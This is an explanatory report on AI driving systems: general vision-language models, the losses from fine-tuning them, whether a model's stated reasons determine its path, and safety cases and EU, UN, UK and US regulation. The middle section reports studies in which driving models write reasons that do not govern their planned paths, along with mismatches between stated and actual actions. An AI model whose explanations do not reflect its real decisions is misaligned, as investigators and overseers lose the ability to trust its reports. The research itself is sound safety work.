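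A third argument is that one model could work in many cities and vehicles. Wayve says it has tested its system in hundreds of cities without mapping them first, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026). But Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, attributes this to not having to map roads or write code for local quirks, which is an argument for end-to-end learning rather than for starting from a general model. Foutter and colleagues trained a VLM-based planner on American recordings and found that its path error was about 12% higher in Germany. That loss is modest, but models trained only on driving can transfer too. One that was trained in Boston then learned to drive in Singapore by self-play.

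### What fine-tuning can cost

Fine-tuning can erase some of the knowledge that made the general model attractive. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with 7,285 questions about what affects a car's behaviour. Suppose a car approaches a green light with a pedestrian beside the crossing and a parked car on the right. The car keeps going because the light is green. The pedestrian would matter if she stepped out, and the parked car doesn't matter. Random guessing would get 45.8% of the questions right.

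| General model | Score | Driving model built on it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason-2 | 70.6% | Alpamayo 1.5 | 36.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.0% | UniDrive-VLA | 54.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.0% | OpenREAD | 63.8% |

Alpamayo 1.5 scored worse than guessing, so lost knowledge can't be the whole explanation. Either it makes systematic errors or it often gives answers that the scoring software can't read and so marks wrong. Chembu and colleagues attribute the differences between models to training rewards. The losses were smallest when the reward graded answers separately from the path, and largest when it tied the model's reasoning to familiar paths. If they are right, developers can avoid most of the damage, but the explanation is based on only four pairs of models.

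Fine-tuning also taught these models to drive. UniDrive-VLA's average path error was 0.68 m, compared with 3.68 m for the general model it started from, although the test scenes came from a dataset that developers often train on. Across all 13 models, question scores and path errors were almost uncorrelated. A model can apparently lose much of its ability to answer such questions and still plan well in ordinary scenes, but developers turn to general models to handle unusual ones.

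Another objection is that general models make confident errors. Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that "even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate", and that you can't click refresh in a car as you can with a chatbot. This is true, but a network trained only on driving can also be confidently wrong, for example about an overturned lorry. The objection is strongest against a car that acts directly on a general model's output.

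Waymo uses its vision-language model (VLM) only to advise the rest of the driving system, because it considers VLMs too slow for real-time control and lacking in spatial awareness on their own. The VLM's advice can still cause harm if it misreads an officer's signal to stop as a signal to go, because a layer elsewhere in the system that checks only for collisions and violations of standard traffic rules might not detect the mistake.

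Developers can speed up a vision-language model by shortening its answers or training a smaller model to copy it. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models that write out their reasoning, warns that the faster model may drive just as well but no longer base its decisions on that reasoning.

A carmaker that starts from somebody else's general model usually can't inspect the pretraining data, so it can't check whether some kinds of road user are missing. It also can't be sure that its test data is new to the model. The driving dataset nuScenes, for example, has been public for years, so its images may be in the pretraining data, and a good score on them could partly reflect memorization. The carmaker can reduce this risk by testing on its own unpublished recordings.

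Retraining a model can also change what it does, as the fault in Waymo's August 2025 release shows. Every learned system carries that risk, but a general model adds to it because the supplier may replace the model with a newer version. A carmaker that switched to the new version would have to repeat its tests, and Qiao and colleagues found that newer versions of general models weren't reliably better at planning a path.

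Model size makes less difference to assurance than one might expect. A VLM is far too large for any existing verifier, but even with a model as small as KE:SAI's, nobody can specify every image that contains a pedestrian. A guard that assumes nothing about the planner works equally well with either model.

### Do the stated reasons determine the path?

If a driving model's written reasons determine its path, engineers can read them to find out why a car made a mistake. But the reasons could mislead an investigator if the model would have chosen the same path without them.

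In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained models on about 50,000 scenes and varied the information each received. In the table, "motion and route data" means text that gives the car's current state, past positions and navigation goal. The scores are for planning three seconds ahead.

| What the model used | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, written reasons, motion and route data | 92.6 | 92.4 |
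| Motion and route data only | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Images and written reasons only | 54.6 | 79.2 |

One model planned as well without cameras or reasons as another did with both. Song and colleagues then took a model that gives reasons and replaced the decision in those reasons with a contradictory one from another scene. Its open-loop score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39. They also mirrored the car's past positions, so a car that had been moving left appeared to have been moving right. In every case they checked, the model still gave correct reasons for going left but planned a path to the right.

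A car can't drive safely without seeing, so these results also show how weak the test is. Over three seconds, a car can usually do well by continuing what it was doing, and the surrounding traffic didn't react to it. Models trained and scored this way can do well with little use of images or reasons. Both could matter more in tests with more hazards.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four models that other teams had released. They edited the reasons each model gave, left the camera images unchanged and measured how far the planned path moved. Rewording can move the path slightly even when the meaning stays the same, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. For comparison, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked out the images.

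| Model | Reasons deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m |
| ORION | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 2.41 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m |

The rewritten decision might replace the model's "nudge left" with "nudge right". This had no more effect on ORION than a paraphrase did. AutoVLA's path changed more when its reasons were missing than when they were wrong. Alpamayo 1.5 responded most to the meaning, but the effect was still only 19% as large as that of blanking the cameras. Chembu and colleagues found that contradictory reasons didn't affect Alpamayo 1.5's path at all, but they tested only one scene, while Manalu and colleagues used 349 driving events.

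A car that responds only weakly to false reasons isn't necessarily unsafe. If someone changes its written reasons to "the path ahead is clear" while the cameras show a pedestrian, the car should ignore the text and brake. But a car that does this is relying on the images, so its written reasons at most partly explain its path.

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether unedited reasons matched the path. When AutoVLA's reasons mentioned going left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes. Alpamayo 1.5's path did so in only 71 of 155, about the rate expected by chance.

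Both figures are hard to interpret. AutoVLA receives a driving instruction, such as "turn left", which could determine the reasons and the path separately. That would explain why they usually agree even though rewriting the reasons has little effect on the path. Alpamayo's reasons often describe small movements within a lane. If the road bends left, a car that moves slightly right to pass a truck may still end up to the left of where it started, which the test seems to count as a contradiction.

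In another experiment, Manalu and colleagues used image-editing software to remove an object that the model had given as a reason. The new reasons never mentioned the missing object, which shows that the text depends on the images. But the path didn't always change when the reasons did. Alpamayo 1.5 first planned to nudge right around a stopped truck. After the truck was removed, it wrote that it would nudge left for another vehicle, but its path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

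Foutter and colleagues, one of whom also works at NVIDIA, think developers can train models to give reasons that match their actions. They built a second model, Pinocchio, to check each link in the chain from scene to description, justification, decision and path. They then rewarded a planner for passing these checks as well as for accuracy. In the German test scenes, every link was consistent in 61% of this planner's responses, compared with 43% for a planner rewarded mainly for accuracy. Its path error was about 4% higher.

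Some of that improvement may reflect Gemini's biases, because Gemini both labelled Pinocchio's training data and graded the results. Foutter and colleagues report that, in the scenes with added hazards, their planner got both the reasons and the path right 1.6 times as often as Alpamayo 1.5. But that was 5 scenes out of 66, against about 3, so the difference could easily be due to chance. They also acknowledge that a model could pass every check and still compute its path without using the reasons.

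Stated reasons are still of some use to engineers. If a model writes that it will yield and then speeds up, something is wrong, and software can flag the mismatch. A match is much weaker evidence that the model is working properly. A certificate of the kind Jackson and colleagues proposed is more useful for assurance than a claim such as "the lane is clear", because it contains lidar points that a guard can check.

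### Waymo and the end-to-end developers

Thirumalai told Axios that purely end-to-end systems fall short of Waymo's safety standard. That claim is about the second choice, whether a car needs structure and a separate check on the learned planner. It isn't an argument against general models, since Waymo fine-tunes one itself.

Wayve thinks written safety rules can make a car less safe in unusual situations. Vijay Badrinarayanan, its vice president of AI, told Reuters that the safety logic of a pre-programmed system "becomes brittle" when something unpredictable happens. According to Claims Journal, Wayve's system produces a "safety map" of the traffic around the car and identifies safe paths. Engineers could therefore inspect an intermediate output in Wayve's system too, but the network learns to produce it from data.

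There is some evidence for each side. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues' rule-based guard helped an end-to-end model on unfamiliar routes and made it slightly worse on familiar ones, the opposite of what Badrinarayanan's argument predicts. However, Waymo's school-bus fault supports that argument, because it involved a design rule that worked until something around it changed.

NVIDIA's position is closer to Waymo's, because it runs a classical stack alongside its end-to-end model. Guan and colleagues point out that some systems called "end-to-end" include safety filters, so the label doesn't show what checks Tesla's and Waabi's cars use.

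All of these companies have money at stake. Strict safety standards favour Waymo. Its parent company, Alphabet, also owns Google, which makes Gemini. Wayve wants to license its software to any carmaker and has raised $2.8 billion from investors and partners including NVIDIA, Mercedes-Benz and Nissan. NVIDIA sells chips and software for both approaches.

Nissan has doubts about Wayve's system even though it plans to use it in a van in Japan by March 2028. Its technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, called the system the "most advanced" but said it is "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions". Siddartha Khastgir, who studies safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, expects end-to-end systems to be quicker to develop but wouldn't call either approach safer.

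Thirumalai suggested a fair way to settle the argument. *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model* (Mathews, 2025) quotes him as saying that if someone matched Waymo's safety at its scale with a different system, "that's great. We'll take that." No other company has published enough mileage for that comparison. Even if one did, its cars would probably differ from Waymo's in sensors, maps and operating domain as well as in design.

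The third choice, about sensors, divides Waymo from Tesla more than from Wayve. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called lidar "a fool's errand" in 2019 and said it was expensive and unnecessary. At a conference in 2025, Thirumalai showed videos in which lidar detected people about to enter the road before the cameras did, including a woman about to walk around a stopped bus. Waymo chose those examples, so they don't show how often lidar detects people first.

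Lidar and radar make a car easier to assure, whatever model drives it. They measure distance directly and fail in different conditions from cameras, so a guard can use them to catch some of the planner's mistakes. The radar rule did this when an end-to-end model mistook a painted wall for open road. In a camera-only car, the guard has to use the same images as the planner.

### An experiment on general pretraining

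Most of the evidence about general models concerns systems that differ in several ways. A controlled comparison would train one network design twice on the same driving data, starting once from a general model's parameters and once from random values. A third version could start from parameters trained on road video, to show whether any benefit comes from general knowledge or just from training on many more images. All three would need the same sensors and guard.

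The researchers would then test each version in closed loop on rare scenes that none had trained on, and count collisions instead of measuring distance from a recorded path. This would take many more scenes than the 66 that Foutter and colleagues used. If one version failed in 10% of rare scenes and another in 7%, the researchers would need to test each on about 1,350 scenes to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

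Repeating the experiment with 10, 1,000 and 100,000 hours of driving data would show whether the advantage disappears as data grows. Retraining each model several times and counting the scenes it passed before but failed afterwards would test whether a general model is harder to assure. Waymo is well placed to run both tests because it has the driving data, a simulator and access to Gemini, and has already run the six-hour version of the experiment.

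## What do safety cases and regulators ask for where proof is missing?

A developer that can't prove its car safe can still make a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the car is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer starts with one claim about the whole car and splits it into narrower claims until a proof, a set of test results or an audit can support each one.

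### A small safety case

Suppose a company wants to run robotaxis in one city, on streets with a limit of 50 km/h (about 14 m/s). The top claim in its safety case is that the cars pose no unreasonable risk there. A real safety case would have to cover every kind of hazard, but this example covers only collisions with anything stationary in the car's lane.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Braking: the car stops in time for anything it detects at least 40 m away | Stopping-distance proof, brake tests on wet roads |
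| Detection: it detects all but 1 in 100,000 obstacles by then | 300,000 recorded and simulated encounters with no late detection |
| Correction: the company finds and fixes what it got wrong | Audits, monitoring of the fleet, records of past faults |

At 14 m/s, a car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at only 3 m/s² stops within 40 m. Engineers therefore have to show that the brakes achieve 3 m/s² in the worst weather the service runs in. The detection claim is statistical, and 300,000 encounters without a failure are just enough to support it with 95% confidence.

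If a car meets a stationary obstacle once every ten miles, it will detect one too late less than once per million miles. The braking proof shows that the car stops for every obstacle it detects in time, so it will also hit one less than once per million miles. Audits and monitoring don't lower that figure, but they limit how long a mistake in it can last.

The detection claim is the most open to doubt, because it assumes that the 300,000 encounters resemble those the cars will have. Suppose one obstacle in 10,000 is something like an overturned lorry. If the company's data contain no such obstacles and the network misses them all, the true miss rate is ten times the claimed limit. Adding simulated lorries would help only if the network responds to simulated camera images as it would to real ones.

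### When is a risk unreasonable?

ISO 26262, the car industry's electronics standard, defines an unreasonable risk as one that is unacceptable by society's moral standards. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* covers type approval for driverless vehicles, which is the official permission to sell a model of vehicle. It counts risk as unreasonable if the overall risk to occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

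A footnote suggests a target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, though manufacturers may justify another measure. At 25 mph, that is one death in 250 million miles. By the 3/n bound, a manufacturer would need to drive 750 million miles without a death to show from driving alone that it meets this target. That is nearly three times as far as Waymo's cars have driven, so a manufacturer that hasn't launched has to rely on other evidence.

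Because this definition uses overall risk, a robotaxi can meet it while increasing the risk to some groups. If human drivers would injure 90 adults and 10 children over some distance, and robotaxis would injure 40 adults and 20 children, the risk is reasonable by this definition because total injuries fall by 40%, even though injuries to children double. The regulation partly makes up for this with specific duties, such as obeying the country's traffic rules. A car that drives past stopped school buses breaks those rules even if its overall risk is low.

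The absence of unreasonable risk is also Waymo's standard for a release. Waymo says it judges this by combining several quantitative methods of evaluation with expert judgement and "proper safety governance". That is sensible, since no single method covers everything. But the description includes no thresholds and no explanation of what happens when a release does well by one method and badly by another.

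### What the standards require of learned components

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a failed chip. A neural network that misses a grey van under a grey sky hasn't malfunctioned, because every part of the computer did what its designers intended. ISO 21448 covers such hazards. It requires developers to identify conditions that could trigger them, reduce the risk in known dangerous situations, search for unknown ones, and set a criterion for how much remaining risk is acceptable.

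ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies to AI in road vehicles. It has developers derive the model's safety requirements from the car's, show that the training and test data are suitable, and argue from evidence that the model meets those requirements. UL 4600 covers the whole autonomous product. It requires a safety case, an independent assessment of that case, and measurements that show whether the case's claims still hold once the product is in use.

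None of these standards requires formal verification. ISO 26262 recommends it for the most safety-critical software, but developers can comply by other means. They may use a proof as evidence in a safety case, and Ghalan and colleagues offer their bounds on steering error for that purpose. Ghalan and colleagues write that car companies have "barely begun to adopt" the method. They also note that these standards assume developers can list the ways a component might fail, which is hardest for the end-to-end models that drive best.

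### Type approval in the EU

Under the EU's rules, a national approval authority, or a testing organisation working for it, reviews what is effectively the manufacturer's safety case, though the rules don't call it that. The manufacturer submits its safety analysis and test results, and the authority audits how the manufacturer manages safety. The certificate for the manufacturer's safety management system lasts at most three years, and the authority can withdraw it earlier.

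The authority must also run or witness a minimum set of physical tests that fit the car's operating domain. In one, a dummy pedestrian crosses the lane at 5 km/h. In another, the vehicle ahead brakes to a standstill at 6 m/s² or more. A third checks that the car does not brake harder than 5 m/s² for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid. The authority picks the speeds and other settings, which makes it harder to tune a car to pass the tests.

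Such tests can cover only a few combinations. For all other situations in the operating domain, the manufacturer has to convince the authority that the vehicle remains under safe control. A formal guarantee would suit this purpose, because a theorem about following distance covers every speed, but the rules don't require one.

Simulation can support an application, but approval can't rest on it alone. The manufacturer has to show that its simulator is credible in five respects:

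- capability, or what it can simulate and the risks of relying on it;
- accuracy, or how closely it reproduces real data;
- correctness, or whether its data and algorithms are sound;
- usability, or what training and experience its users need;
- fitness for purpose, or whether it suits this car and its operating domain.

The manufacturer must keep every version of the simulator that produced evidence and trace each result to a version and set-up. It must also show that the data used to validate the simulator cover the functions it simulates. If the simulator involves chance, engineers must measure how much its results vary and be able to repeat a run exactly. A learned traffic simulator could make its runs repeatable by storing its random numbers.

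Under the credibility rules, the manufacturer documents its own acceptance thresholds. A realism score could count as evidence of a simulation's accuracy, although such scores provide little information about rare crashes. The rules also seem to bar the authority from overruling the manufacturer on whether its simulation staff are competent, which is a strange limit on an outside check.

The EU also limits most driverless vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type per year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), in force since March, is a step towards lifting that limit, first for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. The car must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in its path. This requirement is closer to a formal specification than a comparison with human drivers would be, and it is more realistic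 at low speed because the car can stop within a short distance.

However, the manufacturer specifies the "smallest relevant object" for the tests, which the amendment defines as the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect and react to. Read literally, this definition means that if a system can't detect a toddler, its smallest relevant object is a larger road user, and a test with that object wouldn't expose the problem. But the authority can add its own test conditions.

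### The UN regulation

In June 2026 a vehicle standards forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first global rules for cars that do all the driving themselves. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that two votes added identical rules to a 1958 agreement and a 1998 agreement. Countries in the 1958 agreement accept each other's approvals. The 1998 agreement includes the United States, Canada and China but has no mutual recognition of approvals.

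The version under the 1958 agreement, UN Regulation No. 185, has been adopted but is probably not yet in force as of December 2026. François Guichard, secretary of the working party that drafted it, expected it to take effect in January 2027. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gives a date about a month after the vote, but new regulations under that agreement normally take about six months to take effect, so January is more likely.

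Manufacturers must show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), written shortly before the vote. They do this with a safety case, which an approval authority reviews under the 1958 agreement, while under the 1998 agreement the reviewer depends on the country. The rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after launch than on strict pass/fail tests, according to session records in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

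A careful driver is a higher standard than the average driver, but we lack the mileage data to calculate careful drivers' crash rate. A developer could instead compare the car with a model of a careful driver, one situation at a time. Suppose the model driver reacts in one second and brakes at 7 m/s². At 14 m/s, this driver stops in 28 m, so if a child steps out 30 m ahead, the car must avoid the child too. As with RSS, someone has to choose those numbers, and they determine how demanding the test is.

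Under the UN rules, simulators and other test tools must meet credibility criteria. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal submitted two weeks before the vote, would require manufacturers to document what each simulator covers and its limits. A separate guidance document, still a draft before the working party's September meeting, is meant to help authorities apply the rules consistently.

The working party is still discussing basic definitions. In May an expert from Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users, and others asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. The working party put off the question because the draft already listed animal behaviour that a car has to deal with.

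### Britain and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". The transport secretary authorises vehicles, which must be able to drive themselves safely and legally. The Act counts a vehicle as driving legally if its risk of breaking traffic law is acceptably low, whereas a formal specification would usually rule out any violation. The government planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027. Britain also backed the UN rules, including their criteria for simulators.

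The United States doesn't require federal approval before a car goes on sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and according to Inside Global Tech, none of the standards in force in May 2026 dealt with the safety of automated driving. The regulator, NHTSA, can order a recall when a defect poses an unreasonable risk, but it doesn't check a developer's safety case or simulator before launch.

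That could change if the United States adopts the UN rules. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says that countries in the 1998 agreement are expected to begin writing some or all of a new regulation into national law, or explain in writing why they can't. NHTSA asked the public whether the draft's tests were feasible, whether they conflicted with American standards and how they would affect innovation.

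California requires companies to get separate permits from its motor vehicle department for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public deployment. Under the deployment rules the department introduced in 2018, a company certifies that it has tested its cars and is satisfied that they are safe. The department's main power is to restrict or suspend a permit, as it did with Cruise's in 2023.

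### Can a company argue itself into a release?

The company that wants to launch a car also writes its safety case and chooses most of the evidence. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that people asked to show that a system is safe will tend to find evidence that it is, and that they should instead look for ways it could be unsafe. In 2006, a British air force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that those preparing the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. A robotaxi company with a good crash record could make the same assumption about its next release.

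Where proof is missing, safety cases and regulators usually ask for independent assessment. This helps most when the assessor can test the car or repeat an analysis, and less when the assessor only reads the company's documents. Formal methods have an advantage here because any assessor with a network's trained values can calculate the bounds, as Ghalan and colleagues point out. The assessor would still have to check whether the company had specified the right property.

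A company can also commit in advance to measurements that would show a claim to be false. For example, it might claim that its cars illegally pass a stopped school bus in at most 1 in 1,000 encounters. If the claim were true, the chance of a new release doing so five or more times in its first 1,000 encounters would be at most about 1 in 270. If that happens, the company has to withdraw the claim or the software. This commitment makes bad results harder to explain away, but only for hazards that somebody thought to measure.

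Manufacturers' duties after launch can reveal other faults. The EU's rules require them to report safety-relevant incidents, and the car must record which software version was running at the time, so investigators can link a new fault to a particular release. The UN rules also require continuous monitoring. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, Stefano Ammirati of the FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the UN rules the start of an evolving framework, not "the definitive validation of this technology". But monitoring can't protect the first people who encounter a fault. Waymo's cars, for example, were already driving past school buses when the company noticed the problem.
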